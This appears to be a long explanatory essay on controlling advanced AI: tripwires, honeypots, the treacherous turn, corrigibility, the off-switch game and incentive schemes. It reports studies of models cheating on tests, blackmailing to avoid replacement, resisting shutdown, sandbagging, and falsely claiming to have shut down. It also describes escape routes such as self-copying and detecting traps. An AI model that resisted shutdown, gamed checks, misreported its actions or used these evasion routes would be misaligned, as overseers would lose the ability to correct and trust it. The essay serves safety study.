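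Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two oracles contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Comparing answers therefore works better as an alarm than as a filter. A filter accepts any answer the oracles agree on, so it lets through shared mistakes and coordinated lies. It also blocks answers to hard questions on which honest oracles differ, and these may be the questions people most need help with. An alarm tells the keepers to investigate when answers differ, but doesn't certify answers that match.

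All this requires the oracles to be kept apart, and there is evidence to suggest that even slight contact matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by passing an automatic check without doing the task properly. With no earlier work to look at, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had never seen a cheat. So separating the oracles just before questioning them may be too late, if they have already learned the same bad habit from one another.

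### Machines that recognise the trap

A honeypot works only if the AI doesn't recognize it as a trap. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom compared honeypots to the Garden of Eden in their 2012 paper, and Bostrom later called his fake socket an "Ethernet port of Eden". In the Bible story, God puts a forbidden tree within easy reach of Adam and Eve, and they eat from it. A superintelligence in their place would probably wonder why God had planted the tree there if he didn't want the fruit eaten. A network socket with no obvious purpose in a sealed bunker should make it just as suspicious.

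A machine might then leave the socket alone because it doesn't want to escape or because it suspects a trap, and its keepers would see the same behaviour either way. Bostrom extends this problem to all good behaviour with his idea of the treacherous turn, in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough to succeed. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, illustrates this with a story. Over many years, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general machine in a sandbox. It behaves better as its intelligence increases, so they release it, and it turns on them. Good behaviour was sound evidence of safety only while the machines were too weak to win.

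The value of testing depends on how often a treacherous machine slips up. Suppose the keepers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their machine is treacherous. If a treacherous machine never slips up, it will pass as many tests as a friendly one, and after 20 clean tests the chance is still 50 per cent. But if each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, it has only a 12 per cent chance of passing all 20, and a clean record lowers the chance that the machine is treacherous to about 11 per cent. Slips should become rarer as the machine gets smarter, which would make a clean record weaker evidence that it is friendly.

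Bostrom gave two variations that are harder to guard against. In one, the machine has no reason to avoid being shut down, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It may even plan to set off a tripwire by malfunctioning in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and put more trust in the next machine.

In the other, the machine isn't hiding anything when its makers first test it. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests couldn't have exposed this plan because it didn't exist yet, but a test of what the machine would do with greater powers might have exposed the flaw in its goal.

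By the logic of the treacherous turn, bad behaviour shows that a machine is dangerous and good behaviour shows only that it may be waiting, so nothing it does can count in its favour. That would be an unreasonable way to judge any machine we can examine. To carry out a treacherous turn, a machine has to understand that it is being watched, want something its keepers don't want, and hide this successfully before anyone notices an early clumsy attempt. Machines that improve gradually may well go through a stage of trying to deceive people and doing it badly. Bostrom's argument is strongest if that stage is very short, or if the keepers see the clumsy attempts and ignore them.

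### Late alarms and impatient operators

Even a behavioural tripwire that the machine can't see may go off too late, because it reacts to an act that has already begun. The delay does no harm if the forbidden act is opening a locked file inside the box, but a message to another computer may arrive before the machine stops, and shutting the machine down won't undo what the message did. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

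*The "big red button" is too late*, a paper from Tufts University's human-robot interaction laboratory, proposes testing the machine's decisions before they reach the real world. A part of the system called the ethical core keeps generating imaginary situations, runs them in a simulated world and checks for deviant decisions. The machine must not learn that this part exists or how it works. This arrangement raises the alarm before harm occurs, but its safety depends on keeping the secret from a machine that may be better than its makers at noticing oddities.

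Bostrom stressed that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the machine back on after an alarm, and Danaher noted in a commentary for the IEET that repeated interruptions would make them impatient. Their impatience may be understandable, because most alarms could be false. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the alarm catches every dangerous run but also goes off in 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs there will be about 101 alarms, and about 100 of them will be false. By the time the real one comes, the managers will have restarted the machine dozens of times without harm.

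Making small repairs after a tripwire goes off can be worse than making none. Suppose each new version of a machine is still dangerous, and the tripwire catches 80 per cent of dangerous versions. If the programmers make a minor change after every alarm and try again, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten versions will get through. They will think they have fixed the fault, but they will only have found a dangerous version that the tripwire can't detect. To avoid this, they need to find out why the alarm went off, and be more suspicious of a version that passes after many failures than of one that passes the first time.

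### Why weak machines are worth trapping

Defenders of tripwires accept most of this about a full superintelligence. Bostrom doubted that people could ever be sure such a machine couldn't get around a tripwire, but he still thought tripwires were important during development. A machine that is still learning may not know what a honeypot is, and an early failure gives its makers a chance to change the design while it is still safe to do so.

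Makers can also keep a machine from tampering with its tripwires. Babcock and his co-authors noted that a machine in full control of its hardware could remove them. They proposed dividing the container into separately secured parts so that the machine can't disable the tripwires or find out what they detect.

Honeypots can deter a machine as well as expose it. Suppose that for every real way out of the box, the keepers build nine fake ones that look the same. A machine that can't tell them apart has a 10 per cent chance of escaping if it tries one, and a 90 per cent chance of being caught. If it expects to do reasonably well inside the box, it should stay there. The keepers don't learn whether it is friendly or merely cautious, but for the moment they may not need to know. The deterrent stops working once the machine can tell the real way out from the fakes.

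### Can models tell tests from real use?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The models had to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources into the two groups. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of humans. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models have improved a great deal since, so the leading systems of late 2026 are probably better at this, though the test doesn't show by how much.

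There is evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models in a fictional company, where the models could blackmail a manager who planned to replace them. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

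That comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to think a situation was real may also have led it towards blackmail. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) provides causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. So the premise of the Eden objection already holds in part for models far from superintelligent. They recognise many tests, though by no means all, and tend to behave better in the ones they recognise.

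Models also respond to explicit warnings that cheating has consequences. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for instance by looking up published solutions. Under the sternest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, so a tripwire that detected only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

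These failures are so common that they complicate the measurement of ability too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text by a defined route and under clear rules. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that cheats may seem to have an ability it lacks, and so can set off a tripwire meant to detect that ability. If a model recognised the test and failed on purpose, the tripwire would not go off even though the model had the ability.

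Someone also has to notice the cheating. The US standards agency NIST searched old test records with an automatic tool and had people confirm the cases it found, but warned that the tool could have missed others. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of its records from one well-known set of hacking tasks. The two audits covered different models and conditions, so the gap between 0.3 and 33.0 per cent doesn't measure how much NIST missed. But it does show that a single low figure offers little reassurance unless we know how the auditors searched.

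### What Gray Swan's tests catch

The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, run on 20 models in 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which should make the scenarios harder for a model to recognise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

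OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Cheating rates can differ almost eightyfold between models that people use for similar work, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce this kind of behaviour.

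The tests catch agents that take shortcuts and make little effort to hide them, as the agent that deleted the file did. This is valuable because careless agents can do real damage and a high score is hard to explain away. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, draws the natural conclusion about what such a model might do when more is at stake. But a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a machine planning a treacherous turn would have every reason to behave well on a file-storage task and score close to zero.

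A low average can also hide a concentrated fault. A model would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If a company used it mainly for that kind of task, the model would cheat about 20 per cent of the time. Even if the cheating were spread evenly, a company whose agents completed 100,000 tasks a day would have about 800 cases to find every day.

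## The off switch

People often answer warnings about dangerous machines by saying that somebody can always pull the plug. Most other safeguards depend on being able to shut the machine down, because a tripwire or a gatekeeper does little good if the machine keeps running after the alarm. People can always shut down ordinary software. When programmers find a serious bug, they stop the program and rewrite it.

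Some people add that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat in *The Off-Switch Game*. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, as with Omohundro's chess robot. But having a reason to resist doesn't give the machine the means to do so, and a person standing beside the only computer it runs on is in a strong position.

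### How people could lose the switch

The machine could weaken that position by copying itself. Suppose it has placed 50 copies on other computers, and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the investigators have only about an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50.

Good thought a superhuman machine might also use social manipulation to keep people from switching it off, and the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick made a similar point, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. The machine might not need to persuade the person at the switch if it had protectors elsewhere, such as loyal customers or a company that earns most of its money from the machine.

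Other AIs might also protect an AI from being switched off. In April 2026, Fortune reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect those they care about, or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people may come to rely on a machine so heavily that they can't reset it. If a machine scheduled a city's ambulances, electricity and drug deliveries, turning it off would certainly hurt people that week, while the danger of leaving it on would be only a suspicion. Officials might reasonably wait for better evidence, but by the time they had it, the city would probably depend on the machine even more.

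Designers can do little about that kind of dependence, but they can try to remove the machine's own reason to resist.

### Compensating the machine

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, or of the person, before it defected. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it expects the same score whether the explosives go off or not. Seizing the detonator would then be an extra step that gains it nothing and might go wrong. The AI might still defect, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, so the person could destroy the AI.

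Suppose a machine expects 100 points if people leave it running and 10 if they shut it down. With a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 points. Disabling the switch would raise this to 100, so the machine would give up to 18 points to do so. If its makers add 90 points to its score whenever somebody shuts it down, it expects 100 either way and won't give up even one point to change the chance of shutdown. The makers don't have to understand its whole utility function, as long as they can adjust it.

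The compensation has to change with the machine's prospects. If good luck raises the value of running from 100 to 300, a fixed compensation of 90 leaves shutdown 200 points worse, and the machine again has a reason to resist. If bad luck lowers it to 50, shutdown becomes the better option and the machine has a reason to bring it about. A machine that can't reach its own switch might then do something alarming so that people will press it. Goldstein, whose shutdown-seeking machine would also serve as a tripwire, judged this danger not so serious and noted that such a machine would press its off button itself if it had access to one.

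Armstrong's formula therefore recalculates the correction for every history the machine might have had up to the moment of decision. He doubted that people could sort all possible worlds as this requires. The machine would be better at it, but letting it do so could be dangerous. He also warned that a machine that rewrites itself might undermine the correction, for instance by placing more value on defecting in situations the correction doesn't cover.

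### What indifference leaves out

Armstrong also co-wrote the best-known criticism of his idea. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such a machine has to tolerate or help attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive the people making them. It should also repair a broken off switch, or at least report the fault, and make sure that any new machines it builds are corrigible too.

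An indifferent machine shuts down when somebody presses the button. But it won't give up any points to prevent a shutdown, so it won't give up any to keep shutdown possible either. Suppose it is writing software to control the cranes and bulldozers on a building site. Making them stop safely when someone presses the button would lower its score by 1 point. If it skips this work, a shutdown will leave them running with nobody in charge, an outcome worth −1,000 points instead of 10.

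| | Left running | Shut down, before compensation | Compensation | Shut down, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes obey the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Cranes ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The machine therefore lets the cranes ignore the button, because the compensation rises to cover any shutdown, however bad. For the same reason, the machine won't accept the slightest inconvenience to build an off switch into its successors. Soares and colleagues say that a newer version of Armstrong's method avoids this fault but still makes the machine act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

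Their other main objection is that an indifferent machine judges its plans only by what happens when nobody presses the button. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the machine first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The machine therefore values this plan at 10 points, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. A machine that can't build an arm might instead commit to behaving destructively whenever it has bad luck, so that people shut it down. It would also have an incentive to change any tendency people have to press the button after what it regards as good luck.

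Armstrong's 2010 paper had suggested using something like a quantum measurement as the trigger, so that the probability of triggering would stay constant. A machine can't manage the news in this way if it can't influence the trigger. But operators want to press the switch in response to what the machine does, so its behaviour affects the chance that they will.

Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious patch, which is to penalise deception and tampering. The machine would still search for ways to influence people that the penalty's wording doesn't cover, and they thought it unwise to run such a search even if it was likely to fail. They compared the patch to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

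Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear once a machine has projects in the outside world. If the machine cuts the power to a crane in the middle of a lift, it may endanger the people below, but if it has to make the site safe first, part of the machine must keep running for hours or days. The paper concluded that the problem was still wide open.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem in 2024 as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A later proposal building on his work would give a machine preferences only between futures of the same length. The machine would rather win three chess games than two before a shutdown at noon, but it would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes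 an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way. In small grid games, the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. They learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to play almost as well as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects to how much reward such an agent gives up. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one 1, the agent would still choose the short game half the time and average about 50 coins. He thinks designers should find out how serious the shutdown problem is before they accept a loss that large to solve it.

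### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is not certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot's planned act has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 chance of −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the act only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. That is 4.5 more than acting at once, and the difference is the expected harm that the human prevents.

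The robot accepts being switched off because it takes the human's decision as evidence about whether its planned action is good. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would give the robot no such evidence, so it would do better to protect itself.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e.

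This is more than 2.5 when e is below about 0.39, so the robot should consult even a human who is wrong a quarter of the time. In the paper's own model, people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes surer that the act is good. If it is 99 per cent sure, acting is worth 9.75 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.05e, so it should defer only if the human is wrong less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), so deferring is worse than acting unless the human is never wrong, in which case the two are equal.

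People sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might judge every adult to be about as reliable as that toddler.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of what people want. A robot that has no idea what they want can't tell which plans are worth proposing, and it becomes less useful as its number of options grows. The robot should be as uncertain as its evidence warrants, but its uncertainty will shrink as that evidence improves.

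### When the machine has learned enough

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information. The paper acknowledges that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the example above, deferring to a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 5.85. If the robot could find out by itself whether the act was good, it would get the full 7, so it would do better to disable the switch and investigate. More broadly, once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the "problem of fully updated deference", the title of an Arbital article cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

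This would be fine if the machine had learned the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already explained in 2015 why it might not. They imagined a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, starts drugging people, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off. It is uncertain about how to reach its goal but not about whether the goal is correct, so the programmers' protests can't change the goal.

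Thorstad thinks this pessimism assumes too much. A machine that learns from people should treat an urgent request to stop as a warning. Suppose a robot estimates a 30 per cent chance that its plan is harmful, and that people ask it to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 10 per cent of good ones. A request to stop raises the chance of harm to about 79 per cent and lowers the expected value of going ahead from 2.5 to about −10, so the robot should stop even if it could easily block the switch.

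A machine may also care about human requests. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something disgusting found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley had proved, under several assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to prevent its off button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on. One assumption was that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad replies that an agent with some respect for human wishes would care, at least after a person has asked it to stop.

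Both of Thorstad's replies work only if the machine gives some weight to what people want. They don't apply to the paperclip maker, which could treat the request as strong evidence that people dislike its plan and still continue. So the dispute depends partly on what trained machines will care about in situations unlike their training. Krakovna and Kramar, in a paper Thorstad criticises, assumed that every goal that fits the training is equally likely, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls the assumption implausible. He argues that current AI systems generalise much like a person who has learned not to steal and doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes.

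### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. In Thorstad's account, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

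In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting. It concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that strongly feared deletion should have resisted more.

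These results are good evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. An unfinished task was enough to make his chess robot resist, and it seems to have been enough for the models in these tests. The robot had no competing instruction that it valued more than chess, while the tests suggest that most of the models had an instruction they valued more than their task once the prompt was clear. It is harder to know what a model would do if training had given it a goal that no prompt mentioned.

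Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Schlatter's experiment. Continuing to solve maths problems harmed nobody, the study used a single task, and the persistent resistance came mostly from one model. Two larger studies published later in 2026 used many more situations.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work on programming tasks and observing what the model did next. The models could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of tests on two benchmarks, and in 1.4 per cent of tests based on real developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on one of the benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

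Without the signature system, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some of this may be sensible caution, because any stranger can stop an agent that obeys every stop order. When the researchers hid fake shutdown orders in files the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. But doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. In the developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it.

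Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests only what a model does after it receives a request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents act when a simulated human leaves them a decision that affects the agents themselves, such as whether to shut down, give up computing power or report their own faults. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, the agents acted to protect their own operation in 26.4 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had disobeyed at most 1.1 per cent of the signed orders in the other study. A model can therefore obey a clear order to stop and still avoid stopping when someone leaves the choice to it. Many of these scenarios also put the agent under deliberate pressure. In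 a set of 12 scenarios, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode reduced the share of cases in which the agent blocked the result the human needed from 24 to 12 per cent.

The agents' reasons were mixed. When they protected themselves, they mentioned their own fate in 37 per cent of cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of conversations, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The increase looks more like concern for the clinic than self-preservation. But in another test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of conversations when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not.

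The headline rate also depends on what counts as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though they accept that it can be reasonable, and it is what the robot should do in the off-switch game.

Other cases are harder to excuse. In 35 per cent of the conversations that showed self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step the human needed but never did. In another 9 per cent, it falsely said it had taken a step. An operator who read only the conversation might wrongly believe that the machine was off.

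## Rewards, laws and machines that guard machines

Incentive methods leave the machine free to act but try to arrange its surroundings so that it always gains more by cooperating than by rebelling. If they succeeded, nobody would need to switch it off. In his commentary for the IEET, Danaher compares these methods to raising children, who have their own goals but learn to pursue them in ways that other people accept.

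### Rewards that the machine can't forge

In the simplest reward scheme, operators build the machine to maximize a number, which they raise whenever they approve of what it has done. A machine that can rewrite the computer memory where the number is stored can give itself the top score. It then has no reason to please anyone, but it does have a reason to stop people from resetting the number. Researchers call this kind of self-reward wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

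Bostrom suggested using cryptographic tokens instead. Each token is a long string of digits that works as the key to a cipher. The keepers create the tokens before building the machine, lock them away, and destroy them if the machine tries to take them. The machine can't make up a valid token, so it has to earn each one.

The keepers also make the machine care mostly about the next token. The first token gives it 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have, and each later token gives it 99 per cent of what remains. The tokens are therefore worth 0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099 and so on, which add up to 1. In Bostrom's example, the machine believes that defecting carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 per cent. If it defects, it can expect at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 from the next token. Even if defecting guaranteed it every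 later token, that would add only 0.01, for a total of 0.9802. Cooperating throughout is worth about 0.99. After the first token, the machine faces the same choice with smaller numbers, so it cooperates again.

The scheme depends on the machine believing in that 2 per cent risk. If it were 99.9 per cent sure it could break into the vault and take the tokens undamaged, it would do better to steal them, and a superintelligence might well be right to be that sure.

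Danaher lists Bostrom's own doubts. The machine may not trust the people who hold the tokens, since they could fall ill, make mistakes or lose power to somebody who won't hand them over. If it put those risks at 5 per cent, cooperating would no longer be nearly risk-free, and it might take precautions that endanger everyone. These people may also be unable to tell whether the machine's work is good for them, in which case they will give it tokens for work that only looks good.

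### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's remaining doubt about the tokens was that the machine might suspect its world is a simulation and care less about its keepers than about whoever runs the simulation. But the same suspicion could also make a machine behave well to please the simulators, as it might in a nest of simulated worlds. Bostrom calls this anthropic capture, according to *Superintelligence 13*, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about what kind of observer one is. This can work without anyone building a simulation, as long as the machine takes the possibility seriously.

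How seriously a machine must take the possibility that it is in a simulation depends on what it wants. Suppose the machine assigns probability p to being in a simulation whose owners punish defection. Suppose also that taking over the real world is worth 1 to it, punishment is worth 0, and cooperating is worth c in either case. If it is sure that a real takeover would succeed, it cooperates when c is greater than 1 − p. A machine with modest wants might get 95 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, so a 6 per cent suspicion would be enough to restrain it. The paperclip maker might get a thousandth of what it wants by cooperating, so it would cooperate only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure that it was in such a simulation.

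The machine also needs some reason to think that simulators would favour cooperation. They might instead be running thousands of simulated takeovers to see which strategies work, and keep only the boldest machines. If the machine thinks both are equally likely, the chance that it is in a simulation gives it no reason to cooperate. A machine that wants real paperclips also gains nothing from simulated ones. Unless it expects the simulators to make some in their own world, it should act as if its world is real, because its choice makes no difference if the world is simulated.

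In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it concluded that it was being tested, which is weak evidence that this kind of suspicion can restrain a machine. But anthropic capture would have to work even on a machine that has searched hard for signs of a simulation and found none.

### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) thought people could live safely among machines without examining their values, as they already do among millions of strangers. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots but thought it essential that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most.

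Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery or murder. They wouldn't look for a place where people were stupid and sickly, or choose one by how its people answered a survey of values. He argued that if machines get what they want mainly by trading for it, people "shouldn't much care what exactly they want".

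Relying on shared laws to protect humans is easiest to accept while humans still have skills to sell. For when machines are vastly more capable, Hanson compared humans to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have little work to offer and need their neighbours to respect their property. He thought humans could prosper for a long time if the machines kept the peace with them under the same law that the machines used among themselves. A machine that helped rob humans would then weaken the law that protects its own property. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar argument, that the young could join together and take old people's savings but generally don't.

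Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems built, would always have certain benign values. Hanson replied in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be far easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, and that there are many successful examples in history.

A LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that trade is a poor substitute for shared values. A person gains a lot by trading with the world economy, but she would gain far more if the economy's main goal were to please her. Hanson could accept this point, which is true, because his argument is mainly about what people can realistically achieve. A commenter on Hanson's post raised a more damaging objection. A machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips will trade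 only until it can take what it needs, so the law must also stop anyone from gathering that much power. Hanson's retirees are safe only while there are many machines and none of them can ignore the rest.

### Horses, addicts and better partners

Other writers had similar hopes for law. The researcher J. Storrs Hall wanted people and machines to deal with each other under universal rules of property and reciprocity. The roboticist Hans Moravec trusted markets less. He expected more efficient robots to squeeze humans out of existence unless governments intervened, and he wanted taxes to support the human population.

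Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the danger with the history of British horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. They quote the economist Gregory Clark, who pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage "did not pay for their feed". So even if there were always some work for humans, it might not pay enough to live on.

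Hanson's retirees have one advantage over the horses: they own property. Someone with shares in the machine economy could live on the income without working. But a clever enough machine could take that property legally. It could sell people addictive substances or talk them into bad bargains until they had almost nothing left. It might also change what people want, as advertising and television already do, so that they gave up their power willingly.

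Trade also doesn't protect a weak partner if the strong one can find a better partner. People clear forests to build homes because the land is worth more to them that way. A machine might profit from trading with humans but profit more by getting rid of them and giving their land and energy to other machines.

A government could try to forbid all this, but someone would have to enforce the ban against machines smarter than any human police officer. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that enforcing the law would require trustworthy machines, which people lack. Law would also need time to work, because a small group of machines that gained power very quickly could ignore the courts. They report Sandberg's more moderate view that relying only on law and economics would be problematic, but adding them to other safeguards would make the strategy more robust.

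### Rights for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein revive the argument in a more exact form. They start from the fact that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to strike first. They model this as a game with illustrative payoffs.

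| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

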